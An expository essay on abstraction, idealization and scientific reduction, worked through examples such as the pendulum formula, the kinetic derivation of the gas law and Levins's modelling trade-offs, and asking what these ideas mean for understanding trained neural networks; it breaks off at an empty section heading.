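# Abstraction and reduction in science, and their limits for understanding artificial intelligence

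## What abstraction, idealization and reduction are

Abstraction and reduction are two of the main ways science makes complicated things intelligible. To abstract is to describe something while leaving out some of its features. To reduce is to account for a theory, a property or a behaviour in terms of something more basic, usually the parts. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what each of these achieves, and trained neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, are an unusual new case. Anyone who has the file of such a network can read every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but would still not know, in any useful sense, what the network was doing or why. Biologists usually have the opposite problem, because they can easily observe the animal but have trouble getting at its parts.

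### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the output a score for each animal the photograph could show. The network computes the output using many small units, called neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight. It adds up the products, usually with a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. One common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs of 3 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1 and no constant, the total is 0.5, and so is the activation. If the second weight were −2, the total would be −0.5 and the activation would be zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the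 inputs to the next. The activations change with every input, but the weights of a finished network stay fixed.

The weights start out random and are set by training, not by hand. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a network that learns in this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Engineers choose the number of layers, the rule inside the neurons and the training data, but they do not choose what any particular neuron will respond to, so the weights come with no explanation of what they do.

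### Abstraction and idealization

Any account of such a network that a person could hold in mind must leave out nearly all of the numbers. Philosophers of science distinguish two ways of simplifying a description, abstraction and idealization. Martin Jones wrote in 2005 that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood", while abstraction "involves the omission of a truth" (quoted by Stuart and Kozlov in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*). Godfrey-Smith (2006) makes almost the same distinction in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*. An abstract description leaves a lot out but is still literally true, while an idealized one treats a thing as having features that it clearly lacks, for the sake of simplicity. Some abstraction is unavoidable, since no description includes everything. Scientists could in principle avoid idealization, although Godfrey-Smith thinks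 that science can hardly manage without it.

A model can be both abstract and idealized. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest mathematical model of evolution, which tracks how common each variant of a single gene is in a population. The model is abstract because it ignores the rest of the organism. It is also idealized because it assumes an infinite population with no mutations, and no such population exists.

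Arnon Levy refined this picture in 2018. He treated abstractness as a matter of degree that depends on information instead of truth. One description is more abstract than another if it is less informative about the same subject. Stuart and Kozlov illustrate this view with "mammal", which is more abstract than "red-tailed chipmunk". False descriptions can therefore be more or less abstract too, and two idealized models of the same thing may differ in how much detail they include. Levy also tied idealization to what the person describing knows and intends, so a mismatch between model and world counts as an idealization only if it is deliberate, and is otherwise a mistake.

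### The pendulum

A formula that most physics students learn shows how these ideas work. The period of a pendulum, the time of one full swing out and back, is

T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a string one metre long this gives about two seconds.

The formula has no term for the colour of the bob, the weight at the end of the string. That is abstraction and nothing else. Bobs have colours, the formula leaves them out, and no falsehood results. It has no term for the bob's mass either, but there the omission is something that physicists found out. Gravity turns the pendulum back towards the vertical with a strength of mgL sin θ, where m is the mass and θ the angle between the string and the vertical. The inertia that this turning force has to overcome is mL². Divide the one by the other and the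 mass cancels, which leaves an equation for how fast the swing speeds up or slows down:

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ.

Lima and Arun explain in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* that the exact period given by this equation contains an integral that cannot be written in terms of elementary functions. Textbooks therefore replace sin θ with θ, the angle in radians. The pull is then proportional to the angle, so a wide swing takes exactly as long as a narrow one, and the familiar formula follows.

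But sin θ equals θ only when θ is zero and the pendulum hangs straight down, so treating them as equal at other angles is an idealization. At 30 degrees θ is 0.524 and sin θ is 0.5, so the pull on the idealized pendulum is almost 5% too strong at the end of its swing. This makes it swing too fast, and the formula gives too short a period for every real swing. A correction that Bernoulli found in 1749, quoted by Lima and Arun, multiplies the textbook period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the amplitude, the largest angle that the pendulum reaches. At 30 degrees the factor is 1.017, so the predicted period is about 1.7% too short. A one-metre pendulum kept swinging at that amplitude would fall about 31 swings behind the prediction in an hour. The error grows quickly with the angle. Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, calculated an error of 3.84% at 45 degrees, which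 puts the real and predicted pendulums half a period out of step after about 13 swings. At 90 degrees the error is above 15%.

The amplitude, like the colour, is absent from the formula. A reader who had only the formula could not tell that leaving out the colour is harmless while leaving out the amplitude rests on a false assumption. They would have to know the derivation or take measurements. The case also supports Levy's point about intention. A physics teacher who writes down the formula today, knowing its limits, is idealizing, but Galileo was not, because, as Graber-Mitchell recounts, he mistakenly believed that the period was the same at every amplitude.

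Whether 1.7% matters depends on what the formula is for. Luo and Chua (2026) use the equation sin θ = θ to make this point in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, and add that the answer is still not arbitrary, because the size of the error is a fact about the world. At an amplitude of 5 degrees, the formula is wrong by just under 0.05%, far too little to notice with a stopwatch. But according to *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012), a grandfather clock with that swing and a pendulum whose length was set by the formula would lose between four and eight minutes a week.

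Angela Potochnik has argued that scientists mostly do not need to check their idealizations, and that idealizations are both rampant and unchecked. Luo and Chua reply that this is right only if checking means comparing the model with a complete description of reality, which nobody has. They think it is enough to show that a model comes close, in the respects that matter, to another model that we have reason to think is more realistic. Bernoulli's correction does this for the pendulum. The correction vanishes as the amplitude shrinks, and its size shows up to what amplitude the simple formula is accurate enough. The corrected model is still idealized, since it assumes a weightless string and a vacuum. Comparison with a more realistic model seems a reasonable standard, and a much easier one to meet than comparison with a complete description.

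Experimenters can also alter an object to make it more like its idealized model. When Lima and Arun tested formulas for a pendulum's period at large angles, they used a small, heavy lead cylinder as the bob to reduce air resistance. They hung it on cotton thread because nylon stretched.

### Where the distinction strains

The pendulum is an easy case because each assumption can be identified and tested separately. *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (Sánchez-Dorado, 2025) describes a harder one. In the 1950s the oceanographer Marie Tharp drew maps of the Atlantic floor from ships' depth soundings. She left out the water, but to show the bare floor she had to invent shadows, as though sunlight fell on it. She also stretched the vertical scale by a factor of forty to make the Mid-Atlantic Ridge visible. She and her colleagues filled in areas without soundings using educated guesses. The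 maps showed a rift valley along the ridge's crest and became central to the acceptance of plate tectonics. Sánchez-Dorado concludes that omission and invention could hardly be separated in this work, and that abstraction here also meant finding order in scattered data.

Her more general objection is that the parts of a system depend on one another, so leaving some out can misrepresent the rest. She cites Collin Rice's example of a description of development that omits the environment and so misrepresents how genes contribute. Godfrey-Smith concedes something similar about equations. One can mention a pendulum without mentioning friction, but an equation of motion with no friction term describes a pendulum that never stops.

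I̶t is probably best to treat the distinction as a test for each omission taken separately.

Omitting a feature from a description introduces a falsehood if putting the feature back would change the answer. Adding the colour of a pendulum's bob would not change the answer, so a description without it is only incomplete. The same test applies to describing a network by its ten most active neurons, since the omitted neurons may or may not affect the output.

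When an abstraction proves useful, people may infer that whatever it leaves out does not exist. Godfrey-Smith is more concerned with a subtler error, which is mistaking a summary for an object. For example, people come to see heritability, a statistic that summarizes variation in a population, as a separate cause at work inside organisms.

### Three meanings of reductionism

Reduction tries to explain a whole in terms of its parts. The word "reductionism" covers three claims, which Counterbalance's *Three Types Of Reductionism* credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with distinguishing in 1974.

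- Ontological reductionism is a claim about what exists: complex things are nothing but organized collections of simpler ones.
- Methodological reductionism is advice about research: to learn about a whole, such as a cell, study its parts, such as its molecules.
- Epistemic reductionism is a claim about knowledge: scientists can derive the laws and theories of a higher level from those of a lower one, as physicists derive the gas law from the motion of molecules.

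Accepting the ontological claim does not commit anyone to the epistemic one, though people often assume it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* notes that epistemic reduction does not follow even from the other two claims together. The ontological claim is about what things are made of, whereas epistemic reduction involves deriving statements about one level from statements about another, which requires some link between the two levels' vocabularies. For example, someone can accept that every printed sentence consists of ink and paper without believing that the rules of spelling follow from the chemistry of ink, which has no term for a word or a misspelling.

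A determined reductionist will answer that the rules of spelling could be derived from a complete physics of writers, readers and schools, though not from the chemistry of ink. That may be right, but it needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the fact that everything involved consists of atoms. Critics such as William Wimsatt also dispute the methodological advice, arguing that researchers who look only at parts systematically overlook features of the whole.

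For neural networks, the ontological claim is about as secure as such a claim can be. A network consists of stored numbers and arithmetic, and engineers can list every operation. They can also calculate its outputs from its weights and inputs, but the results are more numbers. Statements such as "this model is translating from French" and "this model is guessing" use a different vocabulary. A network can therefore be readable but unexplained, because to derive such statements from the weights, someone must first work out which patterns of activation amount to translating or guessing.

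### Prediction, control and understanding

How much the gap matters depends on whether one wants an explanation for prediction, control or understanding. Prediction means saying correctly what will happen, control means bringing about what one wants, and understanding means grasping why something happens well enough to see what would change if conditions were different. The three are easy to confuse because they often go together.

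A clockmaker can control a clock with very little understanding, by shortening the pendulum a little whenever the clock runs slow, without any theory of why this works. Someone who has followed the derivation above knows why a heavier bob would not help and why the clock would slow down if the pendulum's swing grew wider. A model can also explain something but predict it badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* observes that toy models, which are extremely simplified and keep only one or a few causes, usually predict poorly and seem to serve other goals.

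More detail may help with one aim and hurt another. Elgin argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that too much information hides the patterns on which understanding depends, so some features of a thing ought to be neglected. She also argues that many real regularities show up only under idealizing assumptions. The pendulum alone does not support so strong a claim, because its exact equation contains everything in the simple formula and more, and the main advantage of the simple formula is that people can use it.

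For a trained network, the three aims are almost completely separate. Anyone with access to the network can predict its output for a given input by running it. Engineers also have a good deal of control, since they can reward the outputs they want and adjust the weights until those outputs become common. Neither prediction nor control requires knowing how the network arrives at its answers. But without that knowledge, a developer who has run ten thousand test questions still has to guess whether the network will behave similarly on a question nobody has tried.

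## Reducing one science to another, 1958 to 1974

Confidence in epistemic reductionism, the claim that scientists can derive the laws of a higher level from those of a lower one, peaked around 1960. In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis*, Oppenheim and Putnam (1958) proposed that all of science might one day reduce to the physics of elementary particles. They considered this unproven but credible enough to work on.

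### A ladder of six levels

Their hierarchy has six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. Everything above the lowest level is made of things from the level below. A higher-level science "micro-reduces" to a lower-level one if the lower one deals with the parts of the higher one's objects, explains every observation that the higher one explains, and is at least as well systematized.

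Oppenheim and Putnam suggested that psychology might be reduced to physics in steps. Neurons might explain psychological laws, biochemistry might explain neurons, and atomic physics might explain the molecules. If each step succeeded, psychology would have been reduced to physics, even though nobody had ever derived a single person's behaviour from particles. Critics of reductionism often objected that nobody could explain human behaviour using atomic physics, and Oppenheim and Putnam agreed that trying to do so directly would be absurd.

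Oppenheim and Putnam also saw that a claim to have reduced one science to another could easily be empty. Suppose someone invents the property "Tran", which an atom has if it belongs to a transparent substance. They could then say that water is transparent because all its atoms are Tran. This looks like an explanation at the atomic level but explains nothing. To rule out such cases, Oppenheim and Putnam allowed each level only the terms that scientists already used for it, such as position, mass-energy and charge for particles. Naming a group of artificial neurons after the behaviour it accompanies deserves the same suspicion.

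Another weakness of their definition is that it requires no link between the two theories beyond the observations both explain. Chemists once held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explains the same fires and more, so by this definition it reduces the phlogiston theory, even though it actually replaced that theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* adds that without such a link, a reduction cannot explain why the older theory worked.

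### Nagel's model and the gas law

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel described a reduction as an explanation that deduces the laws of one science from the assumptions of another. Sometimes the two sciences share a vocabulary, as Galileo's account of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics do. More often the laws to be derived contain a term that the more basic science lacks. Nagel pointed out that, apart from some irrelevant exceptions, a valid deduction cannot have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises. The deduction therefore needs an additional statement that connects the terms, which philosophers now call a bridge law.

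His main example was the law for an ideal gas, pV = NkT. Here p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero, and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Mechanics has no term for temperature. A simplified derivation follows.

1. Treat the gas as N tiny, perfectly elastic molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L.
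2. A molecule that hits a wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It returns to that wall after a time 2L/vₓ. Its average force on the wall is the one divided by the other, mvₓ²/L.
3. Divide by the wall's area, L², and add up all the molecules. The pressure is p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where the brackets mean an average over the molecules.
4. Assume that the molecules favour no direction. The average of vₓ² is then a third of the average of v², the square of the full speed. Writing ū for the mean kinetic energy, ½m⟨v²⟩, gives pV = (2/3)Nū.
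5. Add the bridge law ū = (3/2)kT.
6. Substitute it into the result of step 4: pV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the mean energy of a molecule is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy travels at about 517 metres per second. A litre of gas at atmospheric pressure contains about 2.4 × 10²² molecules, and their combined energy of motion would lift a 15-kilogram suitcase by a metre.

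Temperature comes in only at step 5, so the reduction depends on what kind of statement the bridge law is. Nagel argued that it isn't true by definition, because people who say their milk is at 10 °C know what they mean without knowing anything about molecules. That leaves a convention or an empirical hypothesis, and he thought it could be either, depending on how a physicist sets out the theory. If the physicist can work out the molecules' mean kinetic energy only from the temperature, the bridge law is a convention that gives "mean kinetic energy" an experimental meaning. If the physicist can calculate that energy from other measurements, such as the gas's viscosity, the bridge law is a hypothesis that could turn out false.

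Many later philosophers held that temperature in a gas must be the same property as mean kinetic energy, not just correlated with it. In *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics* (1982), Kuipers noted this demand and another difficulty. The standard bridge law also works in reverse, so it can be used to derive pV = (2/3)Nū from pV = NkT. The algebra alone therefore cannot show which science is more basic. Nagel's informal conditions partly answer this difficulty by requiring independent evidence for the reducing theory and a reduction that leads to new or better laws. Mechanics easily meets these conditions, since it also covers planets and pendulums, which the gas law does not.

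### Corrected theories

Most real reductions are not strict deductions. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration, whereas in Newton's theory gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre. At the top of a 100-metre tower it is about 0.003% weaker than at the foot. This difference is too small to measure with a stopwatch, but the two theories still contradict each other, so Galileo's law cannot be deduced from Newton's theory. Newton's theory implies a slightly different law, which Galileo's approximates.

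Kenneth Schaffner revised the model in 1967 to account for this fact. In his version, scientists derive a corrected form of the old theory. The corrected form must predict more accurately, closely resemble the original, and show both why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. His standard example was optics, where physicists used Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism to derive modified versions of older laws about reflected light. Bernoulli's correction to the pendulum formula is a similar example on a smaller scale. Nagel accepted approximations too, and in 1970 he argued that a reduction could include them among its auxiliary assumptions.

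From the late 1970s the "New Wave" reductionists, among them Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and John Bickle, tried to do without bridge laws as premises. They proposed building an image of the old theory entirely in the new theory's vocabulary and then comparing the two. If they match closely, the reduction is "smooth" and the old theory's objects survive under new descriptions; if they match poorly, it is "bumpy" and those objects are rejected, as phlogiston was. Some New Wave reductionists expected neuroscience to eliminate parts of everyday psychology in this way.

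According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Ronald Endicott objects that bumpy cases are replacements and smooth ones are Nagel's model restated. He seems right about the smooth cases, because someone must still say which item in the image corresponds to which old term. The New Wave's sliding scale is still useful, because it allows for reductions that preserve some of an old theory and discard the rest. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) returned to Nagel's model and defended it, arguing that the alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that do not refute the model.

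### Why study by parts works

None of these models explains how researchers can learn about a whole by studying one part at a time. If everything in a system strongly affected everything else, they would have to study it all at once. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that many complex systems don't require this because they are nearly decomposable, meaning that their components interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between groups. His example was heat flowing through an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles (summarized in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*).

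Some invented numbers show the effect. Two rooms contain two cubicles each. Every minute, heat flow between the cubicles in a room cools the warmer one by 25 per cent of their temperature difference and warms the cooler one by the same amount. Between cubicles in different rooms, the figure is only 0.25 per cent. One room's cubicles start at 30 and 22 degrees, and the other's at 18 and 10.

| Time | Difference within each room | Difference between the rooms' averages |
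|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 degrees | 12 degrees |
| 1 minute | 3.96 | 11.88 |
| 10 minutes | 0.007 | 10.9 |
| 69 minutes | practically 0 | 6.0 |

For the first ten minutes, someone who studied one room and ignored the other would get every temperature right to within about 0.6 degrees. After that, someone interested in the whole building could ignore the cubicles and track one temperature per room. Both simplifications depend on coupling being much stronger within rooms than between them. If heat passed between rooms as easily as it does within them, temperature differences within and between rooms would shrink at the same rate, and neither room would settle to a single temperature before the whole building did.

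Simon also argued that such systems should be expected in nature, using a parable about two watchmakers who are often interrupted by phone calls. *The Architecture of Complexity*, a set of University of Colorado course notes, gives the numbers. Each watch has 1,000 parts. Tempus must start from scratch after every interruption, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins those in tens, and then joins the ten larger pieces into a watch, making 111 assemblies in all. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus finishes about one attempt in 23,000. Hora completes nine assemblies in ten and loses only a few minutes' work on the others. On this argument, evolution favours complex things built from stable pieces. The argument does not carry over directly to a trained neural network, because training adjusts all the weights together rather than joining finished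 parts.

Groups may also overlap. Simon suggested that a chart of who talks to whom would show a society's groups as clusters of dense interaction. Understanding Society's *Complex systems* (2011) objects that trade unions and business lobbies do not sit inside any one larger unit. A lobby may influence both a government department and a hospital company, so dividing the system along official boundaries will split the lobby.

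Simon thought that working out the behaviour of a whole was far from trivial, even when its parts and their laws were known, but he did not conclude that wholes have some extra ingredient. In his words, "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist."

### Money, pain and jade

In 1967, Hilary Putnam, who had helped set out the hierarchy of sciences in 1958, gave one of the best-known arguments against reduction. An octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is very different from a human one. If so, pain is not a single kind of brain state, and no bridge law can identify it with one. Philosophers call this multiple realizability.

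Fodor (1974) turned the idea into a general argument about the "special sciences", meaning every science except basic physics. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* gives a simple example of reduction from cookery. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. A chemist can derive this law by identifying each kitchen term with one chemical term: baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide.

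Money has no such counterpart in physics. Fodor wrote that a payment may involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque (quoted in Elffers, 2019, *Linguistics as a "special science"*). He accepted that every payment is a physical event but denied that economics therefore reduces to physics, because the events that count as payments have nothing interesting in common physically. A physicist could describe them all only with a list: wampum, or banknotes, or signatures, and so on.

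Some reductionists accept the list and identify the higher-level property with having at least one property on it. But whoever compiles the list of payments needs economics to know what belongs on it.

Jaegwon Kim raised a different objection in 1992, using jade as an example. Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, finds that they all share some property, and then learns that every piece was jadeite. The tests give no reason to expect that property in nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. If pain is also several different kinds of thing, Kim argued, there are no laws about pain in general. There may be laws about human pain and others about octopus pain, and each could reduce separately to the biology of its species.

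Fodor replied in 1997 that physically different things often do obey the same higher-level laws, whatever the case with jade. He asked why there is anything except physics, and admitted that he didn't know. Loewer (2009) took up the question in *Why is there anything except physics?* For money, at least part of the answer is easy, since people accept cheques because cheques buy what coins buy. In other cases, Kim's argument has force until someone finds what makes the different realizers behave alike.

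Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the conclusion does not follow even if Fodor is right about money. If physics can explain each payment, it can explain them all, although the explanations differ. The economic law covers more cases, while each physical account explains its own case in more depth. Sober saw no objective reason to prefer breadth to depth. Some researchers now argue, however, that a coarse description can carry more causal information than a detailed one.

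In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro questioned the premise of multiple realization. They argued that physical variety is not enough, and that the realizers must do the same job in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't qualify, but a simple corkscrew and one with two levers might. By this standard they found much less multiple realization in brains than philosophers had assumed. In a neural network, for example, an engineer can reorder the neurons in a layer, moving their weights with them, and the network will still perform exactly the same computation. It would be odd to count the reordered network as a second way of doing the task.

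Nagel's own example also counts against the argument. Temperature is mean kinetic energy in an ideal gas, but the radiation in an empty oven also has a temperature, and it contains no molecules. The derivation above still holds, because it needed a bridge law only for gases. Multiple realizability then rules out a single bridge law that covers every case, but not local reductions. Lawrence Sklar concluded from such cases in 1993 that multiple realizability is a problem for reducing the theory of heat, but the opposite conclusion seems more reasonable.

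### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted reduction, agreeing that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws. But he rejected the "constructionist" idea that scientists could start from those laws and rebuild the universe. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. AI researchers later applied this idea to abilities that seem to appear only in larger models.

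Anderson's simplest example was ammonia, which chemists draw as a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the pyramid has an electric dipole, meaning a negative end and a positive end. This puzzled him as a student, because he was learning that nothing has a dipole. The laws of quantum mechanics treat the pyramid and its inverted form alike, and a state that does not change over time must have the same symmetry as the laws.

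The pyramid does change. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out. It does this by quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross barriers they lack the energy to climb. The state that doesn't change is an equal mixture of both pyramids, and it has no dipole.

Anderson then considered larger molecules and crystals. Hydrogen phosphide, with twice the mass of ammonia, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed inversion in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, made by a living thing, always twists the same way and never flips. In some crystals the reverse arrangement has the same energy, yet the crystal would not switch to it on its own in the lifetime of the universe. The laws remain symmetrical, but the object stays in one asymmetrical state. Physicists call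 this broken symmetry, and it means that the symmetry of the laws is a poor guide to what a large object will look like.

He challenged readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without ever thinking of the molecule as a pyramid. Chemists can now compute it accurately, but they usually start by fixing the atomic nuclei in position, which builds the pyramid into the calculation. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, was harder still, and physicists had every fundamental law they needed for thirty years before anyone explained it.

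A more technical part of Anderson's argument concerns sharp changes of state, such as freezing, which are mathematically exact only for infinitely many particles. Anderson wrote that to derive them from basic laws, a computer would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite one. Jeremy Butterfield replied in *Less is Different* (2011) that physicists can deduce the new behaviour by taking the limit of ever larger systems, and that an approximate form of it appears well before the limit. Anderson's own remark that an atomic nucleus is already "approaching macroscopic behavior" fits this rather well.

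So Anderson's examples are evidence about what people can work out, and in what order, but they do not show that the basic laws leave anything undetermined. Even in Nagel's case, physicists had thermometers and the gas law long before anyone derived that law from mechanics, and it is hard to see how someone who knew only about colliding particles would have thought to look for temperature. Anderson still wanted the sciences to draw on each other. He expected working from the parts to the whole to be all but impossible, but thought that analysis from the whole to the parts could be very fruitful, and cited what biochemistry had done for genetics.

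### Where philosophers stand

In their April 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scientific reduction, Van Riel and Van Gulick write that the mainstream view in philosophy of mind is some version of non-reductive physicalism, which holds that every mental event is a physical event but mental properties do not reduce to physical ones. Most philosophers of science have given up the programme of unifying the sciences through reduction, largely because straightforward reductions hardly ever occur. Schaffner fell back on treating reduction as an ideal that scientists should achieve where they can.

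Much recent work starts from explanations that scientists actually give. Mechanists such as Carl Craver explain what a whole does by the organized activities of its parts, but disagree about whether to call that reduction. Gillett (2025) argues in *Reduction, Emergence, and the Metaphysics in Science* that philosophers have neglected this kind of explanation, which appeals to a thing's composition. Patricia Palacios holds that some reductions in physics are compatible with emergence, the appearance of new behaviour at a higher level. Van Riel and Van Gulick admit that it is sometimes hard to tell whether all these writers mean the same thing by "reduction".

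## When leaving out detail improves an explanation, from 1966

Reductionists and their critics mostly argued about whether scientists could derive an account of a whole from an account of its parts. Even when scientists can do this, the more detailed account may not be the better explanation. Population biologists met this problem early because they could describe their subject in almost unlimited detail.

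### Levins's trade-off

By the 1960s biologists had evidence that species can evolve about as fast as their numbers rise and fall. A faithful model of an ecosystem would therefore have to track genes, ages, health, several species and a changing environment at once. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, guessed that this would take about 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would take a lifetime each to measure. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations. Faster computers have since weakened that objection, but Levins also argued that even a correct solution, written out as sums and products of all those quantities, "would have no meaning for us".

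Biologists therefore had to simplify, and Levins thought they could not have generality, realism and precision at once. Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured a few things about one stock of fish and made exact short-term predictions about it. Physicists who had moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags, and hoped the errors would cancel out. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and predicted only which of two populations would have more of something.

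Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a modeller cannot always vary these three qualities independently, so the trade-off cannot be necessary. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, instead attributes the trade-off to the complexity of living systems and the severe limits of the people studying them. That seems closer to what Levins wrote. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, complains that participants in the debate have still said too little about such practical limits.

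If every model contains false assumptions, a result may come from those assumptions rather than from nature. Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they shared. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions. He derived it from one model with two habitats and another with a continuous range of habitats. Both left out genetics and assumed that populations move towards an optimum, so he added a model of a single gene, which gave the same result.

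Levins contrasted this with the claim that fast-breeding species have smaller populations on average. The claim followed from a standard equation for growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its rate of increase and K the number the environment can support. But he traced the result to an unintended feature of the equation, in which a high r also makes an oversized population shrink faster. If predators also remove a fixed share p of the population, it settles where r(K − x)/K = p, so x = K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5, so faster breeding now means a larger population.

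Levins also described how a few quantities can stand in for many. Population geneticists sum up everything that an animal's genes do for its survival and reproduction as "fitness". Such quantities, which he called sufficient parameters, contain most of the important information about their own level, but nobody can recover the underlying details from them. An environment may be uncertain because it varies over time, because it is patchy or because food is scarce, and scientists cannot tell which from the uncertainty alone. Scientists also have some choice in how to define a sufficient parameter. Levins gave two formulas for how many resources a species effectively uses, and saw no fact that would make either the true one. Both give 2 for an animal that eats two foods equally, but for one that eats them in a ratio of nine to one they give 1.38 and 1.22.

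### Laws that explain without being true

Nancy Cartwright extended the point from ecology to physics in her book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). The law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies in terms of their masses and the distance between them. Taken literally, it is wrong about any two bodies that also carry an electric charge. Two protons repel each other electrically about 10³⁶ times more strongly than gravity attracts them, so the force on each is nothing like the one the law gives. Physicists could make the law true by restricting it to bodies on which no other force acts, but it would then apply to almost nothing and could not help explain the many cases in which gravity is one of several forces. Cartwright concluded that the fundamental laws explain a great deal because they do not describe what happens. The equations that engineers fit to a particular amplifier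 are closer to the truth but explain less.

The usual reply is that the law describes gravity's contribution to the total force, and that physicists have a rule for adding forces. Cartwright denied in 1983 that these separate contributions exist. The reply works well for forces, which add up, but is less convincing where influences change one another, as genes and environment do in development.

### How much of the mechanism to include

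Mechanists have reason to want detail, since they explain wholes by their parts. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a mathematical model explains something the brain does, rather than merely redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism responsible.

One of their test cases was a model of finger movements that Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz published in 1985. People who wag their index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up will suddenly find the fingers moving as mirror images. The model has one variable, φ, for how far the fingers are out of step. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and 180 degrees for parallel movement, and it changes according to

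dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Near 180 degrees, a small deviation ε changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it shrinks as long as b is greater than a/4. The model assumes that b falls relative to a as the fingers speed up. Once b drops below a/4, any small deviation grows and parallel movement collapses. Near zero the rate is −(a + 4b)ε, so mirror-image movement remains stable at any speed, and speeding up never makes people switch from mirror-image to parallel movement.

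Kaplan and Craver did not count this as an explanation, because no one had found anything in the nerves or muscles that corresponded to a or b. That seems too strict if understanding means seeing what would change under different conditions, which the equation shows. But nothing in the equation indicates why b falls.

Some critics took the mechanists to mean that more detail is always better. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that biologists often explain a mechanism by describing how its parts are connected and almost nothing else. One example is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Z switches off as soon as the signal to X stops, but it switches on only if the signal lasts long enough for Y to build up. If that takes ten minutes, a three-minute signal will not affect Z. The loop therefore filters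 out brief signals, whichever genes it consists of.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini replied in 2016 that such abstraction is part of mechanistic explanation, not an alternative to it. To explain how a type of neuron fires, a neuroscientist has to leave out whatever differs between neurons of that type.

Craver has also rejected the view the critics attributed to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports him as saying that ideally complete explanations would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. In 2020 he and Kaplan restated their position as a demand for more *relevant* details, which removes most of the disagreement about how much detail an explanation needs. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. To explain why Z stayed off during a three-minute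 signal instead of switching on, we need to know about the delay but not the chemistry of Y. The chemistry becomes relevant if we ask why the delay was ten minutes instead of twenty.

### Showing that details are irrelevant

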